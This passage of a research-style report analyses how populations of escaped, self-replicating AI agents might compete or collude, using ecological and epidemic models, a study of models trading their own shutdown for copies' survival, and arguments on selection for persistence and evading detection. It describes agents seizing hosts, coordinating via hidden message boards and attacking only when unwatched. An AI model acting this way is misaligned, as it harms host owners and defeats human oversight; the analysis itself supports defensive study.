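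Collusion helped the sellers but made their customers pay more. Independently released agents in the same position might agree not to bid against each other for computing power, or to keep off each other's hosts. Malware operators rarely seem to have managed this, possibly because a new rival could appear at any time and they could seldom see who was breaking an agreement.

### If the agents had different developers and goals

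The agents in all these cases were similar, but independently released agents might run on models from several companies and follow instructions from people unaware of one another. The Hugging Face incident alone isn't enough to predict how such agents would cooperate, because several motives would have produced the same behaviour. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) proposes to distinguish the motives by changing the situation. When its copies' interests conflict with its own, an agent that had been helping them out of concern for them should continue, while one that had been helping because they shared its goals should stop.

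Perrault and Wilder tested this with three models in a simulated economy. Each model had to pay ten credits a round for its computing, and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. It chose between offers that gave different amounts to itself and to another model. Perrault and Wilder varied the payments, the starting balances and what they told the model about its situation. They described the other model as a "continuation" or a "fork" of the first, two words for exactly the same kind of copy, or as having the same weights, different weights, or different weights but similar goals.

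The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol treated the other model when its choices were private.

| Description of the other model | Valued the other's credits as much as its own | Accepted its own shutdown to give the other 10,000 extra credits |
|---|---|---|
| Its own continuation | Yes | Often |
| A fork of itself | Yes | Almost never |
| Different weights, similar goals | Yes | Almost never |
| Other descriptions | No, less | Almost never |

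Similar goals mattered more than shared weights. Sol valued the credits of an unrelated model with similar goals as highly as its own, but placed less value on those of a model that had the same weights and an unspecified goal. This suggests that agents from different developers could cooperate as readily as copies if their goals were similar. These preferences may depend on wording, however, since the choice between the words "continuation" and "fork" decided whether Sol would give up its own existence.

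Sol became more generous with credits when it learned that future partners would see its choices, which suggests that its cooperation depended partly on reputation. However, this did not make it more willing to be shut down for another model. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved much like Sol but showed some concern for keeping every kind of partner running.

Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, valued nearly every other model's credits as much as its own and would let itself be shut down to keep the other running, whether or not anyone would find out. The main exception was a model that spent its spare credits on video games. Fable was more willing to let that model be shut down. When Perrault and Wilder said they would repeat the test many times and score the model on its average earnings, Fable favoured its own copies over strangers, while Sol and GLM mostly kept more for themselves.

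A mixed population might therefore contain some agents that help almost anyone and others that help only agents that have similar goals or could repay them. The generous ones could support agents that gave nothing back. If agents had to pay for their own computing, as in this simulation, the generous ones could lose their place on a host because of this support.

Perrault and Wilder caution against using their results to predict behaviour elsewhere. The models chose from written menus in an obviously artificial setting, and GLM mentioned in 19% of its ordinary responses that it might be in a test or simulation. The study also found that a model's written reasoning didn't always reveal why it had changed its behaviour. This was less of a problem when researchers could read the full reasoning, as Wijk and colleagues could, but it is a reason to treat the Hugging Face agents' stated motives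 carefully.

Different goals would probably matter most where agents couldn't all succeed. The OpenAI agents used computers that OpenAI paid for, so a newcomer added help without taking another agent's server. On a server with room for only one large model, a newcomer would be a rival even if it had the same general goal, such as making money.

Cooperation would be harder to start among agents from different developers, because agents built on different models would be worse at guessing where the others might leave a message or what they meant by it. A group with only a few members might also be below the size at which cooperating groups shrink. But language would be much less of a barrier than it was for the programs in Tierra, since nearly all these models can read a request in plain English. Public websites are also open to agents of every kind.

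Trust would be a bigger difficulty. The Hugging Face agents mostly assumed, correctly, that the messages they read came from agents in the same position as themselves. OpenAI found that they did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. On an open network, the same message could come from a criminal, a defender or an agent that wanted their resources. A group this trusting could grow quickly there, but an outsider might be able to redirect it with just a plausible message and a deadline.

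## What population models say about rivals and allies

An agent that arrives on a host can be a rival that takes resources from the agents already there, or an ally that helps them get more. Ecologists have studied for about a century how rivals and allies affect populations of animals and diseases, and their equations help identify which facts about AI agents would matter most.

### Two populations with limited room

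The Lotka-Volterra competition equations are close relatives of the predator-prey equations that Toyoizumi and Kara used for counter-worms. They describe two populations that hold each other back:

d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(1 − (*N*₁ + *a*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁)

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(1 − (*N*₂ + *a*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂)

Here *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the populations, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change over time *t*. Each *r* is the rate at which a population would grow if it were small and alone. Each *K* is a carrying capacity, the size at which a population would stop growing if it had no rival. The interference *a*₁₂ is the effect of one more rival on population 1's growth, divided by the effect of one more of its own members, and *a*₂₁ is the same ratio for population 2. An interference of 0.5 means that two rivals slow a population's growth as much as one of its own members does.

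Suppose both populations grow at the same rate and could each reach 1,000 alone. If the interference is 0.5 in both directions, each population stops growing when its own size plus half its rival's reaches 1,000. Both settle near 667, or about 1,333 in total.

At an interference of 1.5, the same calculation gives 400 each, but that balance is unstable. If one population gets slightly ahead, it holds its rival back more than it holds itself back, so the gap widens until one has 1,000 members and the other has none. Since the two grow at the same rate, the one that starts out larger survives.

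*Within-Host Dynamics of Multi-Species Infections* (Eswarappa, Estrela and Brown, 2012) uses these equations for two kinds of parasite in one host, and allows negative interference to represent parasites that help each other. Its formulas give the following results for two populations that could each reach 1,000 alone.

| Interference in both directions | Larger population | Smaller population | Total |
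|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 667 | 667 | 1,333 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| −0.5 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

If the help is stronger still, beyond −1, both populations grow without limit in the equations, but in reality they would run out of hosts.

Sharing gives a larger total here because populations with an interference below 1 partly use different things. A program that sends spam and one that shows fake antivirus warnings might have a low interference. Two cryptocurrency miners on one processor would have an interference of about 1, or more if they deleted each other. Agreeing to stop fighting wouldn't be enough to give them the larger total, because they would still have only one processor between them.

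Strong interference gives an advantage to whichever population is established first. Malware that closes off the way it got in has this advantage, but only while it stays on the machine. If defenders removed the winning population of 1,000, a rival could grow into the same space, much as Aisuru took over many of Rapper Bot's devices. The equations fit Kimwolf's growth less well because they assume fixed carrying capacities, but Kimwolf's operators found a way to reach new devices.

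### Two viruses on one network

A head start matters less if infected machines keep recovering and becoming available again. In 2012, Prakash, Beutel and colleagues, in *Winner Takes All*, modelled two viruses that spread over the same network. Each computer is healthy or has one of the viruses, never both. An infected computer infects each healthy neighbour at a rate β and recovers at a rate δ, after which either virus can infect it again. The strength of a virus is

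σ = λβ/δ

where λ measures how well connected the network is. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records which computers are linked.) If every computer is linked to every other, λ is roughly the number of computers. A virus that lasts twice as long on each machine is therefore as strong as one that spreads twice as fast.

A virus on its own dies out unless its strength is above 1. Prakash and colleagues proved that when two viruses compete and the stronger one is above 1, the weaker one dies out whatever the shape of the network, even if it would have survived alone.

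Two viruses with strengths of 6 and 4 were simulated on several networks, including 1,000 fully linked computers and a model of the social contacts of people in Portland, Oregon. According to the model's formula, the stronger virus alone would end up on about 833 of the 1,000 computers, and the weaker one alone on 750. When both spread together, the weaker virus grew for a while and then died out. Competition slowed the stronger virus at first, but it ended up on as many computers as it would have without a rival.

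Neither virus in this model can delete the other. The weaker one dies out because it needs at least 250 healthy computers to replace the machines it loses to recovery, and the stronger one leaves only 167. On a fully linked network, the model's equations are the competition equations with an interference of 1 and carrying capacities of 833 and 750. An AI agent could therefore displace another without attacking it, if it spread faster or stayed longer on hosts that both could use. For this to happen, hosts would have to change hands fairly often, as they did in the Hajime botnet.

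Prakash and colleagues give three reasons why a weaker competitor sometimes survives in practice. It may do better with a particular group of hosts, the network may have parts with few links between them, or the competitors may be so evenly matched that neither wins for a very long time. All three could apply to AI agents. An agent with a small model might hold on to phones that are too weak for its rivals, and agents that use the same model might be nearly equal in strength.

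The result also depends on the rule that no computer can have both viruses. Prakash (2012), in *Understanding and Managing Propagation on Large Networks*, relaxed this rule by multiplying the rate at which a virus infects a computer that already has the other one by a factor, ε. No computer can catch both viruses if ε is 0, and having one has no effect on the rate of catching the other if ε is 1. *Interacting viruses in networks* compares the cases in between to web browsers, since a person who uses Firefox can also install Chrome.

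On a fully linked network with strengths σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₁ is the larger and both are above 1, the weaker virus survives if

ε > (σ₁ − σ₂)/(σ₂(σ₁ − 1))

For strengths of 6 and 4, the threshold is 0.1, so the weaker virus survives if infected computers are more than a tenth as easy for it to enter as healthy ones. An operator who blocked nine of every ten attempts by a rival would bring that rival close to dying out.

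Prakash simulated these two viruses with ε at 0.4, and both survived. According to the formulas, the stronger virus infects about 72% of the computers and the weaker one 51%. About 32% have both, and 91% have at least one, compared with 83% when the stronger virus is alone. Partial sharing therefore raises both the number of infected computers and the average number of infections on each.

He proved the exact limit only for fully linked networks. For others, he conjectured that the weaker virus survives if ε is above 1/σ₂, which is 0.25 in this example. He reasoned that the weaker virus would then have an effective strength above 1 even if every computer already had the stronger one. Newman studied a different model of two pathogens competing for the same hosts and found that both can spread only when transmission is fairly easy but not too easy.

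If ε is above 1, a computer infected with one virus is easier for the other to infect. A virus with a strength of 0.5, too weak to last alone, can survive alongside one with a strength of 3 if ε is above 2.5. Ryuk relied on Emotet and TrickBot in a similar way. Even two viruses that would each die out alone can survive together. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, both disappear unless ε is above about 7 and a large share of the network is infected with them at the start.

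### Why several strains can be worse for the host

The total damage depends on how many machines are infected and how much each infection harms its host. Biologists call this harm virulence. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) reviews the usual explanation for why parasites don't all become as harmful as possible. A parasite that multiplies faster infects more new hosts each day but kills its host sooner. Selection therefore favours an intermediate level of harm, which produces the most new infections over the life of the host.

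A second strain in the same host can upset this balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that a mild strain infects 0.3 new hosts a day and its host stays infectious for 6.7 days on average. A harsh strain infects 0.4 a day, but its host stays infectious for only 3.3 days. Alone in a host, the mild strain causes two new infections and the harsh one 1.3. If both are in one host, either can end the infection, which then lasts 2.9 days on average. The mild strain then causes about 0.9 new infections and the harsh one 1.1. Being mild no longer benefits the first strain, because the harsh one shortens the infection anyway.

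Many models make this prediction, but *Cooperation and virulence in acute Pseudomonas aeruginosa infections* notes that it has little empirical support. *The expression and evolution of virulence in multiple infections*, however, reports that most experiments find mixed infections at least as harmful as the worst of their strains alone. This doesn't necessarily show that competition made any strain more aggressive, since a mixed infection may be as harmful as its worst strain simply because it contains that strain. In Lively's model in *Evolution of virulence* (2005), unrelated parasites sharing a host each reproduced no faster than before, but total harm could still rise because there were more of them.

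A mixture of parasite strains can do less harm than a single strain if growth depends on cooperation, because some strains live off what others produce. *Kin selection, quorum sensing and virulence in pathogenic bacteria* describes an experiment in which more closely related bacteria did more harm, because they cooperated more and so grew faster. In the standard models, parasites compete by growing faster, so a mixture does more harm.

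Direct attacks between strains can protect the host too. *SPITE VERSUS CHEATS* studied insects infected with bacteria, some of which made toxins against competing strains. Infections were more harmful overall when the bacteria didn't make these toxins. In *Microbe-mediated host defence drives the evolution of reduced pathogen virulence*, the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* became less harmful over generations in hosts that also carried a protective microbe. The researchers thought the protective microbe was exploiting substances that *S. aureus* released to collect iron, so *S. aureus* no longer benefited from making them.

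Eswarappa and colleagues worried most about parasites that help each other multiply. They assumed that harm is proportional to the number of parasites, so two populations with negative interference do far more damage together than either could alone. Their example is HIV and tuberculosis. They also suggest that such partnerships might be rare among the infections we see because the partnerships kill their hosts.

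Which of these cases fits AI agents depends on how they do harm. An agent that uses up a rented server's capacity risks alerting the owner, so it may last longer if it uses less. A second agent on the server could remove the incentive to hold back, as the extra programs did on machines sold by pay-per-install services. An attack that needs many agents is more like the case of the cooperating bacteria, and a group of near-identical agents might do more damage than a mixed group.

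The biological theory also relies on selection over many generations. AI agents could instead agree to limit their use of a host, though each would have an incentive to break the agreement.

### A population that grows only when it is large

The two weak viruses that survived together had to start with many infected computers. Cooperation within a single population can also make survival depend on starting numbers. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone, and ecologists now call such a benefit from numbers an Allee effect. In a strong Allee effect, the population shrinks if it is below a certain size and grows if it is above it.

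In October, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) applied this idea in *Ecology of AI Agents* to misaligned AI agents that take over computing resources to run more agents. They describe their theory as a toy model meant to make assumptions explicit, not to give precise predictions. An agent joins the population only when it is running and can help to add others, so the population can include existing agents that the group recruits but not copied files of weights.

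The simplest version has no cooperation. During an interval of average length τ, each of *N* agents makes its own attempt to add agents. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a success adds κ agents on average. Meanwhile, the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because they run out of computing budget or defenders shut them down. The equation is

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*q* − μ)

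The population grows if *q* is above μ/κ. If 20% of the agents disappear in each interval and each success adds one agent, more than 20% of attempts must succeed for the population to grow. This threshold is the same for ten agents as for ten thousand, because gains and losses are both proportional to *N*. Without cooperation, a shrinking population can start to grow only if its agents become more capable or conditions become easier.

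In the version with cooperation, all *N* agents work on one attempt. It succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds κ*N* agents:

τ d*N*/d*t* = *N*(κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

The break-even success rate is still μ/κ, but now a larger group may reach it when a smaller one can't.

To find out how *p* changes with *N*, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each further level of the tree multiplies the work by a fixed amount and solves a fixed share of the cases that were still failing. They also assume that useful work is proportional to the number of agents. Doubling the group then always removes the same share of the remaining failures:

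1 − *p*(*N*) = (1 − *p*₀)(*N*₀/*N*)ᵍ

Here *p*₀ is the success rate of a group of *N*₀ agents that someone has tested, and *g* is the collaboration gain, which sets how fast failures decline as the group grows. The threshold *M* is the size at which *p* reaches break-even:

(*M*/*N*₀)ᵍ = (1 − *p*₀)/(1 − μ/κ)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, which uses illustrative values, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, break-even is 20% and the gain is 0.035. The group's failure rate is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, times the break-even failure rate, which puts the threshold at about 463 agents. With this gain, each doubling removes only about 2.4% of the remaining failures, so success rises only to 12% at 32 agents and 18% at 256. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would conclude that the population must shrink, although a population of 500 agents of the same kind would grow.

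The threshold of 463 agents is very sensitive to the gain. Doubling the gain to 0.07 lowers the threshold to about 86, and halving the gain raises it to about 13,400. The example shows how a threshold could arise, but we can't use it to estimate how large a dangerous group would be. The example also requires κ to be larger than μ, since otherwise even a group that always succeeded wouldn't grow.

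### Testing the model's assumptions

The population in this model has no rivals. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (2025) criticises a similar omission in research on diseases and computer viruses, which often models one contagion as if nothing else were spreading. A rival that evicted agents would increase μ, and one that occupied suitable hosts would reduce κ. Either change would raise the break-even rate and therefore the threshold. But the model doesn't include the rival's own growth or the possibility that two populations would cooperate.

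Crawley and Tanaka also leave out scarcity. They keep κ constant, so the thousandth host is as easy to find as the first, though they acknowledge that growth would continue only while resources lasted. If suitable hosts began to run out at 300 agents, the population in the example might never reach 463.

The model also simplifies by assuming a constant loss rate, μ. A larger group is presumably easier to notice, and defenders who find one copy may learn how to find the rest. Agents that depend on a common service can also fail together, as many of those in the Hugging Face incident did. Crawley and Tanaka suggest letting μ vary with the size of the population. If μ rose faster than success did, the population might not grow at any size.

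The results also depend heavily on the assumption that a success adds agents in proportion to the group's size, so a success by 463 agents adds 29 times as many as a success by 16. This would be realistic if the group found a method of breaking in that every member could use. If it gained only one server, the larger group would get very little per member, and its agents might do better to work separately.

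The equations also follow averages, so a population below the threshold is not certain to disappear. A small group could pass the threshold by luck if it succeeded several times early on, and a group just above it could shrink after several failures.

Crawley and Tanaka themselves tested the assumption that useful work grows in proportion to numbers. They tried three alternatives and kept the other values in their example the same.

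| How useful work changes with numbers | Sizes at which the population grows |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | Above about 463 |
| More slowly, because of overlap or coordination | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, because of a bottleneck | Above about 550 |
| Falls again in very large groups, because of congestion | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

Each case still has a threshold, but only for some values of the gain. With the bottleneck, no population could grow, however large, if the gain were below about 0.026.

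The little public data on group size comes mostly from OpenAI, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol with 1, 4 and 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to the results. The gain was between 0.025 and 0.069 on a test of exploiting known software weaknesses, so their illustrative value of 0.035 is plausible for security work. It was between 0.113 and 0.328 on difficult web searches. But each fit uses only three group sizes, many other curves would fit equally well, and neither test asked agents to set up more agents. In the fitted curves, 16 times as many agents produce only about four and a half times as much text on the security test and seven times as much on the web searches.

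### Whether coordination adds anything

Anthropic's search for software weaknesses more directly compares agents that work together with agents that work alone. On the same code, the 45 agents with a shared forum found about as many weaknesses per token as the separate agents.

This partly supports Crawley and Tanaka's assumption about useful work, because a group that wasted much of its effort on coordination would have done worse than separate agents. But it isn't evidence that coordination made each agent more productive. A population threshold arises only when a group can succeed at a task its members would fail at alone, and a single agent can find a weakness without help. If agents do as well separately as together, the equation for independent attempts, which has no threshold, describes them better.

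The result doesn't rule out a benefit on other tasks. Only 12 weaknesses were found by both the group and the separate agents, so each found weaknesses that the other missed. The group's members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of weakness, and Anthropic expects such groups to outperform uncoordinated searches in future. Wijk and colleagues likewise thought that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had gained from working together. But Anthropic didn't repeat the search with groups of different sizes, so the gain can't be estimated.

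It did vary group size in another experiment, in which 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. As the groups grew, agents merged a smaller share of their changes into the common code, and the share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because they rarely edited each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and kept merging their work. The benefit of adding agents may therefore depend on the model, and more capable models don't always collaborate more.

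Groups can also fail to combine what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that no member could tell alone which was better. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. The other models' groups did so 17 to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The search model assumes that agents pool their discoveries, which most of these groups did poorly.

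### Proposals for testing larger groups

Crawley and Tanaka propose two precautions. Under "population pacing", a developer would gradually increase the number of agents it runs together and measure how their abilities change at each step. Under "ecological red teaming", testers would look for signs that a population could expand by itself. They would measure how success at hacking or copying weights changes with group size, how many agents the captured resources could support, and how quickly defenders shut down unauthorised agents. Developers would repeat these estimates for every new generation of models, because more capable agents or better collaboration would lower the threshold for expansion.

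These proposals address a gap in testing. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem, while its published results for groups on security tasks stop at 16 agents. Testing large groups on hard tasks is expensive, but the case for it doesn't depend on the exact form of the population model. If larger groups can do things that smaller ones can't, results from small groups aren't enough.

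In a closed test, a group's success rate is much easier to measure than the break-even rate, which depends on how many hosts are available outside and how quickly their owners and defenders react. Both can change after the test. Pacing also works only for agents whose numbers someone controls. A developer can run fewer of its own agents, but it can't limit how many copies other people start from published weights.

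## Whether rivalry among uncontrolled agents limits or worsens the danger

Independently released agents could be dangerous in two ways. They could do damage for as long as they ran, for example by stealing data or overloading networks. They could also become so numerous or so well hidden that people never got rid of them. Rivalry might affect these two dangers differently. A long fight between two populations could wreck more machines than either would have alone, but leave both easier to remove.

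### Limited hosts and wasted effort

Rivalry could limit the danger because agents compete for hosts. When a server has room for only one large model, each population can't use the hosts its rival holds. This can keep a population smaller than it would be alone, but it doesn't necessarily make the combined total smaller. In the model of two viruses that can't share a computer, the stronger one ended up on as many computers as it would have without a rival.

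Rivalry could reduce the total number of agents if they spent effort on fighting that they would otherwise spend on spreading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a population gains 20% more hosts a week and loses 15% to defenders, so it grows by 5%. If its agents start to spend half their time guarding against a rival, and their gains fall to 10%, the population shrinks by 5% a week. But a population that gained 60% a week would still grow by 15% if its gains were halved to 30%. Wasted effort therefore matters most to populations that are barely growing. Zhou and Freeman suggest that agents on household devices could double in days, which would be much faster growth.

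Fighting also attracts attention. The owner of a server might overlook one quiet agent but would probably notice programs that kept stopping and restarting. But a quiet agent has a reason to remove a noisy rival before the owner investigates. The owner would then see the trouble stop and might assume the machine was clean.

A rogue AI's competition could matter more than the number of hosts. The danger from one rogue AI seems to "depend critically on what it's up against", according to the forum post *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*. In the post's scenario, people have already shut down the AIs that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. That scenario is a good reason to keep capable AI systems running under human control during an emergency. A second uncontrolled agent would be a less dependable ally, since it would have no reason to stop once it had beaten the first.

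### Whether rivals could trust each other

Agents that would rather not fight might still fail to cooperate. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputes the common assumption that several highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude against people. He argues that collusion gets harder as more systems take part and as their histories and goals diverge. It is also harder if the systems have few ways to communicate, if they deal with each other only once, or if a single defector can ruin the plan.

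Independently released agents would meet some of these conditions, since they would have different developers and instructions and couldn't easily check one another's goals. But they could communicate over the public internet as often as they liked, and partial collusion would often be enough. Five agents that agree to share a server don't need the consent of a sixth elsewhere. Drexler was also describing systems whose designers decide what each part can see and which other parts it can contact, and nobody would make those decisions for escaped agents. His argument is a good reason to doubt that collusion is inevitable, but it doesn't show that it would be rare among agents like these.

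The usual objection to Drexler is that clever enough agents would find a way to cooperate whenever all of them stood to gain, including ways that people hadn't thought to block. Even agents with incompatible long-term goals can gain from cooperating, because it lets them avoid losses from fighting. The common reply to the objection, that such agents can't all win and so have little to gain from each other, leaves out these losses. Suppose two agents want control of the same 1,000 hosts. If they fight, each has a 40% chance of getting all of them, and there is a 20% chance that defenders notice and remove both. Fighting is then worth 400 hosts to each agent on average, while an even split is worth 500.

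Making the agreement last is harder. If either agent could later launch a surprise attack with a 70% chance of taking everything, the attack would be worth 700 hosts to it on average, and a promise to keep to 500 wouldn't be credible. Agents would need a way to defeat or punish surprise attacks. Instances of Mythos 5 ended nearly all their conflicts in a truce, but they were copies of one model and could undo most of the harm they had done to each other.

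Even a stable agreement among AI systems might not keep people safe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet into three sectors, and each fortifies its own. The factories go on using up land, water and air until people can no longer survive. The story is fiction, so it can't show how likely such an outcome is.

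### David Brin's case for mutual accountability

The science fiction writer David Brin wants AI systems to compete because he thinks only competition has ever restrained the powerful. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) calls reciprocal competition the only method "that ever tamed human predators". Elsewhere, he gives markets, democracy, science, courts and sports as examples.

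Brin (2023), in *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, says that each of the most powerful AIs would need a distinct identity, so that others could hold it responsible for what it did. AIs would earn memory, processing power or other resources by "tattling" on rivals that misbehaved. Those that grew while behaving well could reproduce, but only by dividing into smaller AIs, so that none became too big for the others to compete with. When a reader objected that this would cause an arms race, and that competitive games need rules and referees, Brin agreed and said that was his point.

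Brin has since proposed that every agent have a unique digital licence and that "white hat" AI fight bad actors on people's behalf, according to Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026). In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he accepts that AIs might find it hard to stay separate enough to "truly and sincerely compete". He also writes that competitive systems quickly fail unless somebody sets the rules.

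Independently released agents would have no referee, so most of the scheme doesn't apply to them. Nobody would pay them for informing on each other, and an escaped agent wouldn't apply for a licence. Licences might still help server owners, who could refuse to run any agent without one. An uncontrolled agent might report a rival without being paid, hoping to take over the rival's server, but the owner might then inspect the whole machine and find the informer too.

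In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety is much more pessimistic about competition but proposes something similar. He suggests that AIs, with help from people, could band together against any AI that tried to seize too much power. He calls this group a Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace. The group would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its members turned against people. Hendrycks still thinks a group of AIs with differing goals would plausibly be less risky than a single powerful one.

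Both proposals depend on people having some influence over the AIs that do the restraining. So they support using supervised AI systems against uncontrolled ones, as in Vermeer's proposal for hunter AIs, but give much less reason to hope that uncontrolled agents would restrain each other.

### Selection among AI agents

Hendrycks mainly argues that competition will favour AIs with traits that are bad for people. Natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between one generation and the next, and a difference in how fast the variants spread, none of which requires biology. The forum post *Adaptive agentic worms are here* argues that a population of self-replicating agents with heritable differences would meet all three conditions.

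Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general formula for how selection changes a trait:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*

Here *z* is the strength of some trait in one agent, such as how hard it tries to avoid shutdown, and *w* is the number of agents it leaves in the next generation, counting itself if it survives. *Z* and *W* are the population averages of *z* and *w*. The first term on the right is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures how the trait changes between an agent and its successors, for instance when an agent edits the instructions it gives to a copy. If all agents are identical and copy themselves perfectly, both terms are zero and the average strength of the trait stays the same.

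Small differences in growth can add up quickly. Suppose one agent in a hundred is a persistent type whose numbers grow by 10% a day, while the number of ordinary agents stays constant. The persistent type becomes the majority in about seven weeks and more than 99% of the population after 100 days. This can happen without any agent intending it. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent's intentions.

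The equation doesn't show which traits will spread, though. Persistence is the safest prediction, because an agent that avoids shutdown lasts longer. Aggression spreads only if it gains more hosts than it loses. Evicting rivals became common among botnets, presumably because it helped the botnets that did it, but thieves remained a minority in most of the digital populations that Jha and colleagues studied. Selection could favour agents that avoid fights if starting them drew the attention of defenders.

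Agents that avoid detection could be just as dangerous as openly aggressive ones. Hendrycks notes that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because many aggressive people restrain themselves when they might get caught. Similarly, defenders who removed every agent they saw attacking could be left with agents that attacked only when nobody was watching.

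Hendrycks accepts the objection that selection has also produced cooperation, as among ants and vampire bats, but he expects AIs to cooperate mainly with each other. People repay favours to those who can be useful to them later, and he thinks people would have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kinship would also lead AIs to favour other AIs. Competition between groups can make members kinder to one another and more vicious towards outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.

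This part of his argument is weaker for agents like those of 2026, which still need people to buy, power and repair the machines they run on. But an agent could use a machine without its owner's agreement. Its interest in keeping the owner from replacing the machine would then be like a parasite's interest in keeping its host alive, rather than a partner's.

Hendrycks was also writing mostly about companies and armed forces that choose AIs under pressure from competitors. A careless company, for example, might prefer an AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" to one that never breaks the law, because the first would have more options. Released agents would have no customers to please, so selection among them would depend more on finding hosts and avoiding removal. This strengthens the argument about persistence and removes one reason for agents to be useful to people.

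### Bystanders and varied populations

Fights between programs harm the owners of the computers they run on. The Welchia worm disrupted check-in at an airline while removing another worm, and attacks by competing botnets have slowed the internet connections of uninvolved people. AI agents fighting over a hospital's server could do more harm than either agent intended.

But the owner can be worse off when the programs cooperate. Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk worked together, and their victims lost access to whole networks, whereas two cryptocurrency miners fighting over a server may do its owner little more harm than one miner would. The damage that fights do to bystanders is therefore a good reason not to encourage them, but it doesn't show that people would be safer if the agents cooperated.

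The argument about removal is stronger. Hendrycks compares a varied population of AIs to a field planted with several kinds of seed, which a single disease is less likely to destroy. Suppose defenders find a weakness that removes 95% of the agents built on one model. If all 1,000 agents in a population use that model, 50 survive. If half use another model without the weakness, 525 survive, and the second type can move onto the hosts the first has lost.

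Variety also makes it harder for the survivors to act together, for the reasons Drexler gives. Defenders might face several small populations that no single measure could eliminate, rather than one large population that could carry out a coordinated attack. Variety would be worse for people if a handful of agents could cause a catastrophe, but if only a large group could, the agents' distrust of each other would provide some protection.

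Defenders can reduce their disadvantage by acting against several populations at once, as the authorities did with four botnets in March 2026.

### Harm that no agent intends

Critch's main point is that competition can harm people even if no particular agent is responsible. He describes processes that continue no matter which agents carry out the steps, such as a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and somebody else can take the lead.

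In Critch's main scenario, companies automate their management because companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another and need people less and less. They produce so much, so cheaply, that regulators struggle to make a case against them. Eventually they use up resources that people need to live. The outcome is the same in his other versions, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers and another in which banks adapt instead of being left out. He concludes that fixing or shutting down particular AI systems may not be enough, because competitive pressure would bring in others to do the same work.

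Botnets partly support this conclusion, since other operators took over Rapper Bot's devices almost immediately. Critch also describes a war between two countries with automated retaliation systems, in which a malfunction in one system triggers both. The conflict over Anthropic's backend escalated in a somewhat similar way.

An objection to the story about companies is that an automated company could serve its shareholders faithfully and still compete. If serving them doesn't put it at a disadvantage, competition gives it no reason to stop. The objection is weaker for independently released agents, which have no shareholders and would often have to give something up to spare people. An agent that left a hospital's server alone would lose that host to any rival that took it over. Competition could then push the population towards more harmful behaviour, even if most agents began with some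 restraint.

Critch's remedy is to reduce competitive pressure and build more cooperative ways for systems to interact. This is difficult but feasible for companies. Among uncontrolled agents, people could reduce the pressure only by leaving more hosts open to them, which would be a bad idea. Securing those hosts would probably make the remaining agents compete harder, but there would be fewer agents.

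### Whether groups become more ambitious

So far this section has considered rivalry among agents whose goals stay fixed. In August 2026 Anderson argued that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the individual agents that form them. If so, the groups competing for hosts would become more dangerous over time, whichever of them won.

He argues that an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access than a modest one, so an agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone and look for help. He expects that as models improve, only agents with very ambitious goals will still get stuck, so they will form most of the groups. Once a group exists, its members may occasionally acquire new goals, and an agent with a more ambitious goal has more reason to persuade others to adopt it. Defenders and accidents will destroy some groups, and the survivors will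 tend to be more persistent and better hidden.

Anderson illustrates the last stage with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI cleared their original message board without realising it was there, and the agents eventually set it up again. Accounts of the incident will almost certainly end up in later models' training data. He doesn't expect this to have a large effect, but repeated incidents could make later models more likely to form such groups.

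He concedes that the incident gives mixed evidence. The group never developed a goal beyond getting its members through a test. He also says it is unclear whether ambitious goals spread more easily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to spread both. He cites Papadopoulos and others, who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit.

The incident only partly fits his account of how groups form. Agents did look for help when they were stuck, but most were stuck because their tasks were nearly impossible, and passing a test is not a very ambitious goal. The argument about survival also doesn't show that persistent groups would be ambitious. A group could be very hard to get rid of and have no goal beyond mining cryptocurrency. Such a group would still be a serious problem for defenders, but they would have less reason to fear that it would attempt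 something much bigger.

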